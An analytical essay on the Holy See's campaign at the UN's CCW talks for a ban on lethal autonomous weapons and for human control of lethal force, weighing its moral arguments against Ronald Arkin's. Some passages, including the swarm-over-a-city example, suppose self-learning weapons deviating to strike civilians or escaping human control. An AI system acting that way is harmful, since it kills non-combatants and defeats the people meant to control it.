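# The Holy See's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons and for human control of lethal force

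## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the Holy See's place in them

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms, but still have no binding rules. In November 2026 a conference of the treaty's parties extended the talks by two years. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has taken part throughout. Its diplomats have argued since 2013 that machines must not decide to kill, and two popes, Francis and Leo XIV, have called for a ban on weapons that do.

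### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is defined by what it does and need not look like the robot soldier its popular name suggests, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in its account of the November conference. Some weapons already in service illustrate the difference between remote control and autonomy. The American MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted drone that can hold its course on autopilot, but a crew on the ground watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow to stop a missile that may be seconds away. The Israeli Harpy goes further. Its operators choose the area and the kind of enemy radar signal to search for, but not the particular radar it attacks. It circles the area until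 its sensor picks up such a signal, then dives into the source and explodes.

The Harpy was designed around 1990 without modern machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence (AI). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, believes AI makes autonomous weapons less predictable. Its advocacy paper for the 2026 conference, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where, and that AI makes this much worse.

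No legally binding definition exists yet. The closest comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body of states that has handled the subject since 2017. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, states provisionally described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target, or if its users employ it only to destroy equipment or to injure people. This wording covers the Harpy but not the Reaper, and it seems to cover the Phalanx in automatic mode. A further provision leaves room for states to exclude certain types of system later.

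Almost every word of this definition has been disputed. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that attends the talks, asked states to drop "lethal" and worried that "identify" could narrow the category. Just before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, put some understandings of the text on record. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, which is not an official record, he told delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that the group had declined proposals to make it depend on a system's purpose or primary function. A government therefore could not take a weapon out of the category by calling it something else. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as one particular formation, and a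 class of targets from which the machine chooses. A drone that hunts any radar of a given type is choosing from a class, and it remains within the definition.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, as the states in the GGE agree. Its rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or order an attack to take every feasible step to spare civilians, including checking the target and cancelling the attack if the target proves to be the wrong one.

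These rules assume that a person judges each attack. The GGE on LAWS wrote in its draft that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Proportionality is a judgement about a particular attack in particular circumstances, and a commander who releases a weapon that will find its own target an hour later does not yet know those circumstances. Unless the commander has made the judgement in advance for the whole range of attacks the weapon might carry out, nobody will have made it when the weapon attacks.

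Governments that see no need for new law can reply that judging in advance is often possible. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over empty sea for twenty minutes can foresee well enough what it might hit. The ICRC partly agrees. It wants to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. It disagrees with these governments over whether existing IHL already makes such prohibitions and limits clear enough. The GGE's text gives it some reason for doubt, since Human Rights Watch complained that most of the prohibitions there merely restate rules that already apply to all weapons.

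IHL also provides for unforeseen cases through the Martens clause, which the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and which later treaties repeat in various forms. Under the clause, conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty expressly bans it. In the GGE's version, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about how far this reaches. Some think that sufficiently broad moral revulsion could make a weapon unlawful. Others treat the clause as a guide to reading the written rules and deny that it can ban anything by itself. How to measure the public conscience is also open to question. Still, the clause is the one place in the law of war where a moral objection counts as a legal consideration, so it is an obvious basis for a church's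 argument.

### A treaty that one state can block

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in October 1980 and which entered into force in December 1983. The convention is mostly a framework, and the actual restrictions are in its five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine.

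Those parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that the other 127 want. According to the German magazine Stern's article *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the resistance at the December 2021 review conference came from Russia, the United States and some others. The conference sent the subject back to the experts. The Swiss delegation, which also spoke for Germany, regretted that certain countries had abused the consensus rule to block changes.

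One argument for the rule is that it keeps the countries that build the weapons in the talks, since a ban accepted only by states without them would restrain few armies. The CCW's history offers a precedent for each side. In 1995 the parties agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them widely, and the ICRC cites that ban as an example for autonomous weapons. A year later they could agree only on tighter rules for landmines, and the governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one elsewhere, the Ottawa treaty of 1997. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaigning groups, had a treaty negotiated outside the CCW in mind when it called the 2021 conference a dead end.

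In 2013 the parties to the CCW asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They produced reports but no commitments. At the end of 2016 a review conference set up the GGE, a formal body open to every party. Despite the name, its members are government delegations. In 2023 the parties gave it the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The group works from a "rolling text" that sets out provisional rough consensus and is repeatedly revised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

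The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, as in den Bosch later told the committee preparing the review conference, according to another United Nations transcript. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a news agency report in The Express Tribune, called the agreement by 128 countries a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Turkey, however, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of the session before the adoption.

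### Who has to be in control, and of what

The campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. In a paper published in April 2013, Article 36 asked what this promise amounted to and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Control is meaningful in this sense only if a person understands the situation, decides on each use of force and can stop it. Somebody who approves whatever appears on a screen, with no means of checking it, takes part in the process without controlling it.

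Governments now mostly use a longer phrase, such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the GGE's draft. The United States has long preferred "judgment". A 2012 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which is compatible with a weapon that nobody is steering. "Context-appropriate" addresses the worry that one fixed standard would treat a ship's gun firing at missiles in open water like a drone over a town. The wording is best read as a compromise that both camps can sign.

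Delegates were still debating what the term meant in September 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) recorded, although the chair had written a background paper on it that year. Observers of the March 2026 session reported that the American delegation objected to the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care", which others found too weak. Turkey stated for the record in September that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch, on the other side of the debate, cared more about the content of the term than its wording.

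The content is a list of measures that, in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states "should" take:

- They should operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- They should make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
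- They should prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time.
- They should be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
- They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

An officer could check a given weapon against this list. But a weapon could satisfy every item without a human deciding on any individual attack, so the list falls short of what Article 36 asked for. Human Rights Watch found two further gaps. The draft dropped an earlier requirement that effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. And the draft says states should ensure control, but it does not prohibit weapons that inherently lack it.

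The demand for human control concerns delegation, or deliberately handing a decision to a machine. The commander who launches a Harpy has delegated the choice of target even if the weapon performs exactly as its makers intended. Researchers in AI safety use "loss of control" for a different situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it. A malfunction, or a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could cause this without anyone having chosen it.

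### A treaty party without an army

The Holy See exchanges ambassadors with some 180 countries and concludes treaties in its own name, though it is not a state and does not claim to be one. It is older than Vatican City, the small state in Rome established by a 1929 treaty with Italy, and legally distinct from it. It also exchanged ambassadors and concluded treaties between 1870 and 1929, when it governed no territory. The organisation Catholics for Choice objects to a religious authority having this standing, and has campaigned since 1995 against the Holy See's taking part in international conferences as states do. No government has taken up the cause, and in 2004 the UN General Assembly expanded the Holy See's rights in the Assembly.

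The Holy See is still an observer in the General Assembly, where it may speak but not vote, so it cannot add to the majorities that pass resolutions on autonomous weapons. Under the CCW it is a full party, with the same formal standing as Russia or the United States. Because the CCW works by consensus, the Holy See could in principle block a text, just as they could. This standing helps it less when it wants a text that a larger power opposes.

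The United Nations, which keeps the official list of parties, dates the accession to 22 July 1997. A declaration by the Holy See (2005) gives 16 June 1997, perhaps because the Vatican counted from the signing of its document and the UN from the document's arrival. The UN's date is the one with legal effect. In its accession declaration, the Holy See called the recent changes to the protocol on mines "insufficient and inadequate" and said it was joining to support a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. It signed the Ottawa treaty, which established such a ban, on 4 December 1997 and ratified it within three months, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Holy See* page.

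The Holy See later acted in the same way within the CCW. When the parties extended the convention to civil wars, they added a clause preserving each state's right to maintain order by all legitimate means. The Holy See accepted the change in 2002 and declared that the clause must be read in conformity with IHL and the UN Charter, as recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*. In November 2005 Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, its representative in Geneva, welcomed the protocol on explosive remnants of war but said the Holy See would have preferred a stronger one. He also asked for a moratorium on sub-munitions, the small bombs that cluster weapons scatter. States banned cluster munitions three years later, again outside the CCW.

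The Holy See helps write the rules of war while seeking to abolish war itself. Its declaration on the two 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, reproduced in the treaty collection of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, affirmed the "fundamentally inhumane nature of war" and named abolition as the final goal. The declaration also welcomed the protocols so far as they relieve suffering, though it called such measures frail. Tomasi likewise defended humanitarian law at a CCW review conference, calling it "an essential safety measure not to be weakened", according to the Jesuit magazine America. The Holy See's case against autonomous weapons therefore does not depend on pacifism, and a government that accepts the law of war cannot dismiss it on that ground.

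The Holy See has no army and no weapons industry. Its closest equivalent to an army is the Pontifical Swiss Guard, which protects the pope and whose recruits, according to the Holy See's declaration in the *CRC Optional Protocol (Armed Conflict) Reservations and Declarations*, are volunteers aged at least 19. This both helps and hurts the Holy See in negotiations. Nobody can suspect it of shielding its exporters or trying to hobble a rival's programme. But it would also give up nothing under a ban, has no soldiers whom an autonomous weapon might save, and has no weapons programme to trade for another state's restraint. It can offer only arguments, with whatever authority they have among Catholics and governments that listen to Catholics.

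### How much a Catholic document weighs

That authority varies with the kind of document. A statement by the Holy See's representative at a UN meeting is a diplomatic act that commits the Holy See as a negotiating party and shows its position. It is not in itself an exercise of the Church's teaching office, and Catholics are free to disagree with its proposals. A papal address or message, such as a speech to heads of government or the yearly message for the World Day of Peace, carries more weight because the pope himself is teaching, though usually for a particular occasion and without settling a doctrinal question. A note approved by the pope and issued by a Vatican department responsible for doctrine sets out teaching more systematically, but ranking it above an address is open to dispute because the address comes from the pope himself. An encyclical, a papal letter to the whole Church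 and often to others as well, ranks above all of these and is among the most authoritative forms of ordinary papal teaching.

The weight of a papal teaching depends on more than the rank of the document that contains it. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, told Catholics to gauge a pope's intention from the character of the document, his manner of speaking, and how often he repeats a teaching. A claim repeated for years in minor texts can thus gain weight before it appears in any encyclical. Even in an encyclical, a moral principle binds Catholics more firmly than a judgement about how to apply it, such as whether a new CCW protocol is the right remedy for autonomous weapons. The campaign began with documents of the lowest rank, the statements that Tomasi and his colleagues read out in Geneva.

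## The first statements, 2013 to 2016: a machine cannot make a moral judgement

The Holy See first raised autonomous weapons at the CCW on 14 November 2013, when Archbishop Tomasi gave a speech, mostly about drones, at the annual meeting of the convention's parties. According to a Holy See explanation published by the website Just Security, he left most discussion of autonomous weapons for the following year's meeting of experts. But Tomasi (2013) did say in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* that the most serious problem was automated systems' inability to make moral judgements over life and death. Such a system, he said, relies "on its programming rather than on an innate capacity to tell right from wrong".

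Tomasi thought the problem remained even with a human operator. A drone's crew may sit thousands of kilometres from the target while a machine carries out several steps of the attack, and if the attack goes wrong it is hard to establish who is responsible. He cited a study in which nearly 30 per cent of drone pilots experienced what the military calls burnout. He asked that operators have training, information and enough time to make a sound ethical decision. He concluded that states should treat any trend towards automation with great caution.

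Tomasi was much firmer on 13 May 2014, at the first informal meeting of experts. According to the text in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he said that machines could not replace humans in decisions over life and death, even if they were programmed well enough to comply with IHL. He said such decisions call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program. He also thought an "ethical governor" would be insufficient even if it worked. The term comes from the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and refers to software that checks each proposed attack against encoded rules of war and blocks any that breaks them.

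In the same speech, Tomasi also said that nobody could be held sufficiently accountable for a machine's violations, and that other countries would soon copy whatever the larger states developed. He argued that a government that loses no soldiers suffers less political damage at home for going to war. He urged the parties to act early, as they had with blinding lasers.

Tomasi's next statement, on 13 November 2014, was mainly about procedure. In *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (Tomasi, 2014), he asked the parties to renew the mandate for the talks and keep an official record of them. He called a purely military view of the subject "artificially reductive" and warned that the CCW still had to discuss armed drones, despite the new talks.

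### From caution to a ban

The Holy See first proposed a prohibition in April 2015. According to the text published by Vatican Radio, Tomasi told the second meeting of experts that it would be wise to prohibit robotic weapons that can kill and that escape effective human control. He was worried about machines with a "capacity for innovation". A longer paper from his mission, dated 16 April 2015, explained that such machines can depart on their own from the area or tasks that the responsible authority set for them. *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2021) includes the paper in its collection of the Holy See's documents.

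Tomasi said that this prohibition was aimed less at autonomy than at the combination of lethal capacity with a possible loss of control. It would therefore also cover a partly automatic weapon that could escape its operators' control. He argued that no program, however sophisticated, can absolutely guarantee that an armed robot will never do what its user has forbidden, because of bugs, hacking and the logical limits of algorithms. The last presumably refers to the result in computer science that no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever behave in a given way. Engineers can still prove such things about particular programs, especially simple ones, so the result supports caution about complex weapons better than a claim about every armed robot.

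Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, went further on 11 April 2016. In a speech reproduced in Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer*, he called on the CCW to prohibit the development and use of LAWS before anyone had fielded them. States had restricted nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines only after human tragedies, he said, and the delay had done harm. He added that LAWS would bring false security because they could not defeat terrorism or win asymmetric wars. This practical argument has little force against a government preparing to fight another state's army.

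A working paper submitted with the speech also set three conditions for significant human control of a robot: a person must be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time, the robot must operate in a closed and fully known environment, and its users must know all of its possible behaviours. By the review conference that December, the Holy See had settled on these texts as its position. Jurkovič referred the conference to the position paper and the working paper in a statement published by Vatican Radio (2016).

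### The argument in four steps

None of these documents sets out the central argument in full, but together they support the following version:

1. Killing in war is lawful only if it rests on a moral judgement about the particular case.
2. Moral judgement is more than following rules.
3. Machines only follow rules or calculate.
4. So no machine may decide to kill.

The first premise draws on the rules of distinction and proportionality. Tomasi said in 2014 that telling a combatant from a civilian, or weighing military gain against human suffering, is not just a technical matter of programming. This argument does not depend on Catholic belief. Human Rights Watch (2012) had already argued that a soldier must understand a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do so.

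For the second premise the Holy See drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who called the ability to apply general knowledge to particular circumstances prudence. Prudence in this sense is a virtue that people acquire through experience, by comparing the situations they have met, and has little to do with being careful. In a 2015 paper, the mission compared the soldier's task with a judge's. A judge has to decide what kind of act has taken place, fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between laws and sometimes break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. The mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules. A designer could add a rule about when to make exceptions, but that rule would need exceptions too.

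The 2016 working paper reconciles the third premise, that machines cannot leave their rules, with the Holy See's warnings that innovative machines might leave the tasks their users gave them. According to the paper, a machine that reprograms itself "would still follow the rules", because it changes its behaviour by a procedure in its program. It can therefore depart from its users' instructions without departing from its program. Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur, developed the point in a 2017 essay in the collection by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi. He argued that a person who breaks a rule for a good reason has understood what the rule means, while a program has no grasp of meaning.

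I find no weaker step than this one when the argument faces a sceptic about human uniqueness.

 

A system trained on examples contains no written rule for recognising a surrender, and its designers may be unable to state one. The Holy See can reply that such a system still calculates, and in 2026 it restated the argument in those terms. But a sceptic can ask whether the human brain does anything that couldn't be described as calculation. The texts of 2013 to 2016 mostly assert, without argument, that it does. Lambert does offer a reason: people can step back and change their whole framework of thinking, whereas a machine can change its framework only by procedures it was given. Governments that do not share this view of the human mind have little reason to accept the third premise as a permanent truth about machines, though they may accept it as true of the machines they have now.

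The conclusion is also narrower than it seems. It forbids leaving the judgement to a machine, but a commander may already have made that judgement before launch. The working paper's three conditions for significant control describe roughly the circumstances in which a commander could do so.

### A fighter who may be surrendering

Lambert's essay includes a good test of the argument, in which a fighter is surrendering with his gun still in his hand but held in a way that threatens nobody. IHL forbids attacking a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

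Suppose the designers of an armed robot tell it to hold fire when a person drops his weapon and raises his hands. A man points his gun at the ground but does neither, so the robot shoots him. The designers add a rule to spare anyone whose gun points at the ground, and the robot then spares a man who is walking to a better firing position. They can keep adding rules about speed, direction and what nearby fighters are doing, but each rule covers only the cases they thought of.

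By prudence, the Holy See means the kind of judgement a soldier would make in the same position. He would ask what the man is trying to do. The answer may depend on a shout in the local dialect, or on whether the man's unit stopped firing a minute ago. If the soldier concludes that the man is giving up, he can hold fire even though the signal is far from clear, because the rule is meant to protect people who have left the fight.

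If the man is not surrendering but only lost and exhausted, he remains a lawful target. A soldier may shoot him or take pity on him. Tomasi had such moments in mind when he spoke of compassion amid the horrors of war. The legal scholar Mauri points out in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that no law obliges anyone to spare a legitimate target. He therefore thinks the appeal to compassion has no legal relevance and at best moral relevance.

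The two versions of the case support different objections to the robot. In the first, the robot misapplies the law, which better sensors and software might correct. In the second, it applies the law correctly, but nobody is there who could have shown mercy. Tomasi relied on the second objection when he said that compliance with IHL would not be enough. This objection would hold however much the technology improved, but it requires a stronger first premise, that even a lawful killing is wrong unless a person could have decided against it.

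### Arkin's objection: robots could behave better than soldiers

The example of the surrendering fighter can also be used to argue for autonomous weapons. A soldier who sees a man with a gun twenty metres away is afraid, and he may die if he waits and is wrong. A robot can wait because it need not protect itself when it is unsure of a target, so it can take risks on a civilian's behalf. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin lists this first among his reasons for thinking that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do.

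Arkin also argues that robots could have sensors that see through walls and could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Designers can leave out fear and anger. Robots can also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He says this probably happened when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence alone might restrain them.

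Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* also relies on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office about soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, which directly supports Arkin's point about emotion.

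These figures show that soldiers fall well short of the law, but not that robots would do better, because nobody had a comparable figure for robots. Arkin acknowledges that his laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, and he lists recognising people who are out of the fight among the profound problems still to solve. He expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations, and not soon. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology could meet international standards, so for some years he and the Holy See could have supported the same measure.

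The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Tomasi told the 2014 meeting that studies show people are innately averse to killing. Arkin cites the best-known study of this kind, by the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall. Marshall reported that of about 400 men interviewed after fighting in the Second World War, only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned whether he collected such data. If he was right, the aversion gives a surrendering man some chance of mercy, as Tomasi hoped. Arkin puts the figures in a section on human failings, as evidence of how hard it is to turn people into fighters.

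### Conforming to a rule and judging

In its 2015 paper, the mission anticipated the point about vengeance. It conceded that combatants driven by emotion have committed terrible abuses, but replied that an officer or soldier seriously trained in the rules and in human values can make war less barbarous. It said this could be demonstrated but gave no evidence. The Iraq survey casts some doubt on the claim, since 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite having received ethical training. Better training might still help, but Arkin has reason to doubt that it would be enough.

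A better reply is that conforming to a rule is different from judging. A mine buried where no civilian ever walks kills no civilians, but nobody would say it distinguishes civilians from soldiers. Similarly, a robot that shoots only lawful targets produces the results of good judgement without judging anything. Lambert, who cites Arkin by name, makes this reply in his essay, arguing that a machine does not become a moral agent by mimicking moral behaviour. He adds that Arkin's proposal shows a loss of confidence in human beings, who can learn to behave decently even in war.

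Arkin can accept the distinction. He writes that robots have no moral agency, that a human must always bear responsibility for their use, and that they need not reproduce the full moral faculties of humans. He continued to defend his position after the Holy See's first statements. In a debate in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he called the present level of innocent civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", and he returned to the subject in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Arkin, 2017), a contribution to a United Nations volume. He disputes the first premise. He thinks that what matters is whether the attack complies with the law and spares the innocent, not whether anyone exercised moral judgement at the moment of firing.

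The reply therefore leaves open whether human judgement should be required even when it leads to more wrongful deaths. If soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in a hundred raids and robots would wrongly kill four, someone who insists on human judgement has to justify the six additional deaths.

One answer is that the autonomous robot should be compared with a soldier who has good machines. A robot that a soldier steers from a bunker has no more need to protect itself than an autonomous one, and a program could block unlawful shots without having the power to order lawful ones. Much of what Arkin wants is therefore available while a person still decides. But an operator can still be angry or careless, and Arkin notes that abuses occur with remotely piloted drones too. Radio links also fail, and some attacks come too fast for a person to respond. Neither Arkin nor the Holy See had figures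 comparing autonomous robots with soldiers equipped in this way.

Tomasi's remark about the political consequences of war for governments suggests another answer. If robots halved the wrongful deaths in each attack, but governments that risked no soldiers ordered three times as many attacks, total wrongful deaths would rise by half. Arkin acknowledges the worry that robots could make it easier to go to war and says he has answered it elsewhere. Evidence would be needed to show whether this effect would outweigh the gain in each attack, and a state fighting in self-defence could reasonably say that it had not chosen the number of attacks.

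Both answers fail if robots would reduce the total number of wrongful deaths. The Holy See would then have to hold that delegating the decision is wrong whatever the results. Catholic moral teaching contains such prohibitions. For example, it forbids deliberately killing an innocent person, even to save several others. But sending a robot against lawful targets is not obviously wrong in this way, and the statements of 2013 to 2016 do not show that it is.

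Lambert tried to supply the missing reason. He argued that the wrong lies on the attacker's side, because the people who ordered the killing no longer perform a fully human act and can hide behind the machine. He denied that it lies in being killed by a robot rather than by a human being, since a napalm attack from a low-flying aircraft respects human dignity just as little. A state could meet part of this objection by making a named officer answerable for everything a robot does. The rest would be harder to meet, because the officer would be answering for a decision he had not made. Pope Francis later looked for the reason in the victim's human dignity.

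## The proposals of 2018 to 2021: unpredictable weapons and an international AI body

Before Francis took up that question, the Holy See's diplomats in Geneva increasingly used a second argument, which does not depend on any view of the human mind. They argued that a commander has to judge an attack lawful before ordering it, and that nobody can make that judgement about a weapon that may do something unforeseen. They also began to propose measures for states to negotiate, including a standard of human supervision, a moratorium, and an international organisation for AI.

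At the annual meeting of the CCW's parties on 22 November 2018, Archbishop Jurkovič repeated his call for a ban. According to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018), he called it an "imperative duty" to act promptly, before LAWS set off an arms race and increased inequality and instability. He also said that such weapons could change war irreversibly by making it "more detached from human agency" (Crux, *Vatican official*, 2018). Less than two years later, in September 2020, Pope Francis used almost the same words before the UN General Assembly, bringing a line from a diplomatic statement, the lowest rank of document, into a papal address. According to Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly*, it was the first time he had spoken explicitly about killer robots.

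Jurkovič spoke again on 26 March 2019, when the GGE discussed what autonomous weapons mean for IHL. One question before the delegates, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), was whether autonomy makes it harder for commanders and combatants to apply distinction, proportionality and precaution. CatholicPhilly's *Autonomous weapons systems threaten peace, says Vatican official* (2019) reported that Jurkovič asked how such weapons could respond to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which are the terms of the Martens clause. OC Catholic reported that he also said in the speech that taking human agency out of the moral equation is a problem for the foundation of law as well as for ethics.

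A government could reply that the clause binds the people who use weapons, and that a rifle can't respond to the public conscience either. But the person firing a rifle can respond to it at that moment, while the person using an autonomous weapon may have finished his part an hour before it fires. Whether this delay matters legally depends on how much he knew when he finished.

Other delegations were already discussing that problem at the same session. Digital Watch recorded that the characteristics under discussion included learning from a complex environment, deciding how to accomplish a mission without human intervention, and predictability. It also reported one speaker's warning that commanders would find it increasingly difficult to understand their systems and to tell whether using them was lawful in a given context.

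The Holy See made its own version of this argument in August 2021, in three statements to the GGE on consecutive days. In the first, on 3 August, it drew attention to "swarms of 'kamikaze' mini-drones", small flying weapons that operate together and destroy themselves when they strike. National Catholic Register's *Vatican* (2021) quotes its warning that swarms without direct human supervision could misidentify targets in cities because of a hidden bias learned from too few examples. The delegation added that the "stochastic", or random, nature of a swarm could lead to excessive injuries and indiscriminate effects. It also said that self-learning weapons might "deviate" and target non-combatants to be more efficient, according to Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021).

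The second statement returned to the argument from moral judgement and called for meaningful human control. The third welcomed other parties' emphasis on ethics and urged states to act quickly. By 2023 the Holy See treated swarms as a present danger rather than a future one. Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu, then its representative in Geneva, spoke of the growing use of kamikaze and swarm drones in conflicts that had become "playgrounds" for testing weapons, according to *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity* by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales.

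### A swarm over a city

The delegation's remarks about bias, randomness and deviation fit together as an argument about what a commander can know:

1. Before ordering an attack, a commander must judge whether it will be directed at military targets and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
2. To judge this, she needs a reasonable estimate of what the weapon will do in the place where she sends it.
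3. A weapon that learns, or that reacts to other machines, may behave differently there from how it behaved in tests.
4. If she cannot tell how differently, she has no reasonable estimate and cannot judge the attack lawful.

Suppose the enemy has hidden dozens of lorry-mounted rocket launchers around a city. The commander has fifty small drones, each with a camera and one explosive charge. The drones search the streets, exchange what they see and divide the targets among themselves.

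The drones' makers trained the recognition software on photographs of launchers, mostly taken in open country. It rarely made mistakes in tests on similar ground, but nobody knows how it will classify a lorry carrying drainpipes down a narrow street in shadow. This is the bias that the Holy See had in mind, and it can arise even if the software stops learning before the drones leave the factory. If the software keeps learning in flight, the version that carries out attacks in the second hour will differ slightly from the one the army tested.

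Learning can also go wrong when the machine recognises everything correctly. Suppose the drones adjust their tactics according to how many launchers they stop. They might learn that a burning bus blocks a street and traps the launcher behind it. Attacking the bus would then be an efficient tactic, but a person who chose it would be committing a war crime. Nobody would have ordered the attack, and the designers may never have thought to forbid it.

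Interaction between drones can make many mistaken strikes at once far more likely. Suppose each of fifty drones has a 2 per cent chance of attacking an ordinary lorry by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the commander can expect about one wrong strike, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If every drone instead uses the first drone's criteria for recognising a launcher, there is a 98 per cent chance of no wrong strikes and a 2 per cent chance of fifty. The average is still one, but the second swarm might kill dozens of civilians in a few minutes, and tests of single drones would not reveal the difference. A real swarm would probably fall somewhere between the two, and the commander would need to know how likely its drones were to make the same mistake.

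If she launches without knowing, she acts wrongly even if the drones happen to hit only launchers, because the law requires a judgement before the attack and she has no basis for one. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions supports this conclusion, since it counts an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in unmanned systems, reached a similar view of swarms without relying on Catholic teaching. In a 2020 paper that the National Catholic Register cites, written for a US Air Force research centre, he argued that armed and fully autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they are likely to be inherently indiscriminate for the foreseeable future. He urged the American government to develop targeting systems that can tell civilians from soldiers,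 and did not conclude that research should stop.

### How much unpredictability is too much

The Holy See picked the wrong property when it objected that swarms are stochastic. Every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, and a commander can still exercise judgement when the odds are known. Gunners can't say where the next artillery shell will land, but they have tables, compiled from thousands of test firings, that show how widely shells scatter at a given range. A commander can use these to decide that a target is too close to a school. Even a weapon that follows its program exactly may leave no room for such judgement if nobody can work out what the program will do in a city.

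Soldiers are a harder case for the argument. A commander has no figures for how often a frightened infantry company will shoot the wrong person, yet the law allows her to send it into the same city. Unpredictability alone therefore does not explain why an army may use soldiers but not unpredictable machines. The Holy See would presumably answer that each soldier has legal duties of his own and can correct a bad order or plan when he sees what is happening. That is a good answer, but it relies on the argument from moral judgement, and people disagree about whether machines could ever exercise such judgement.

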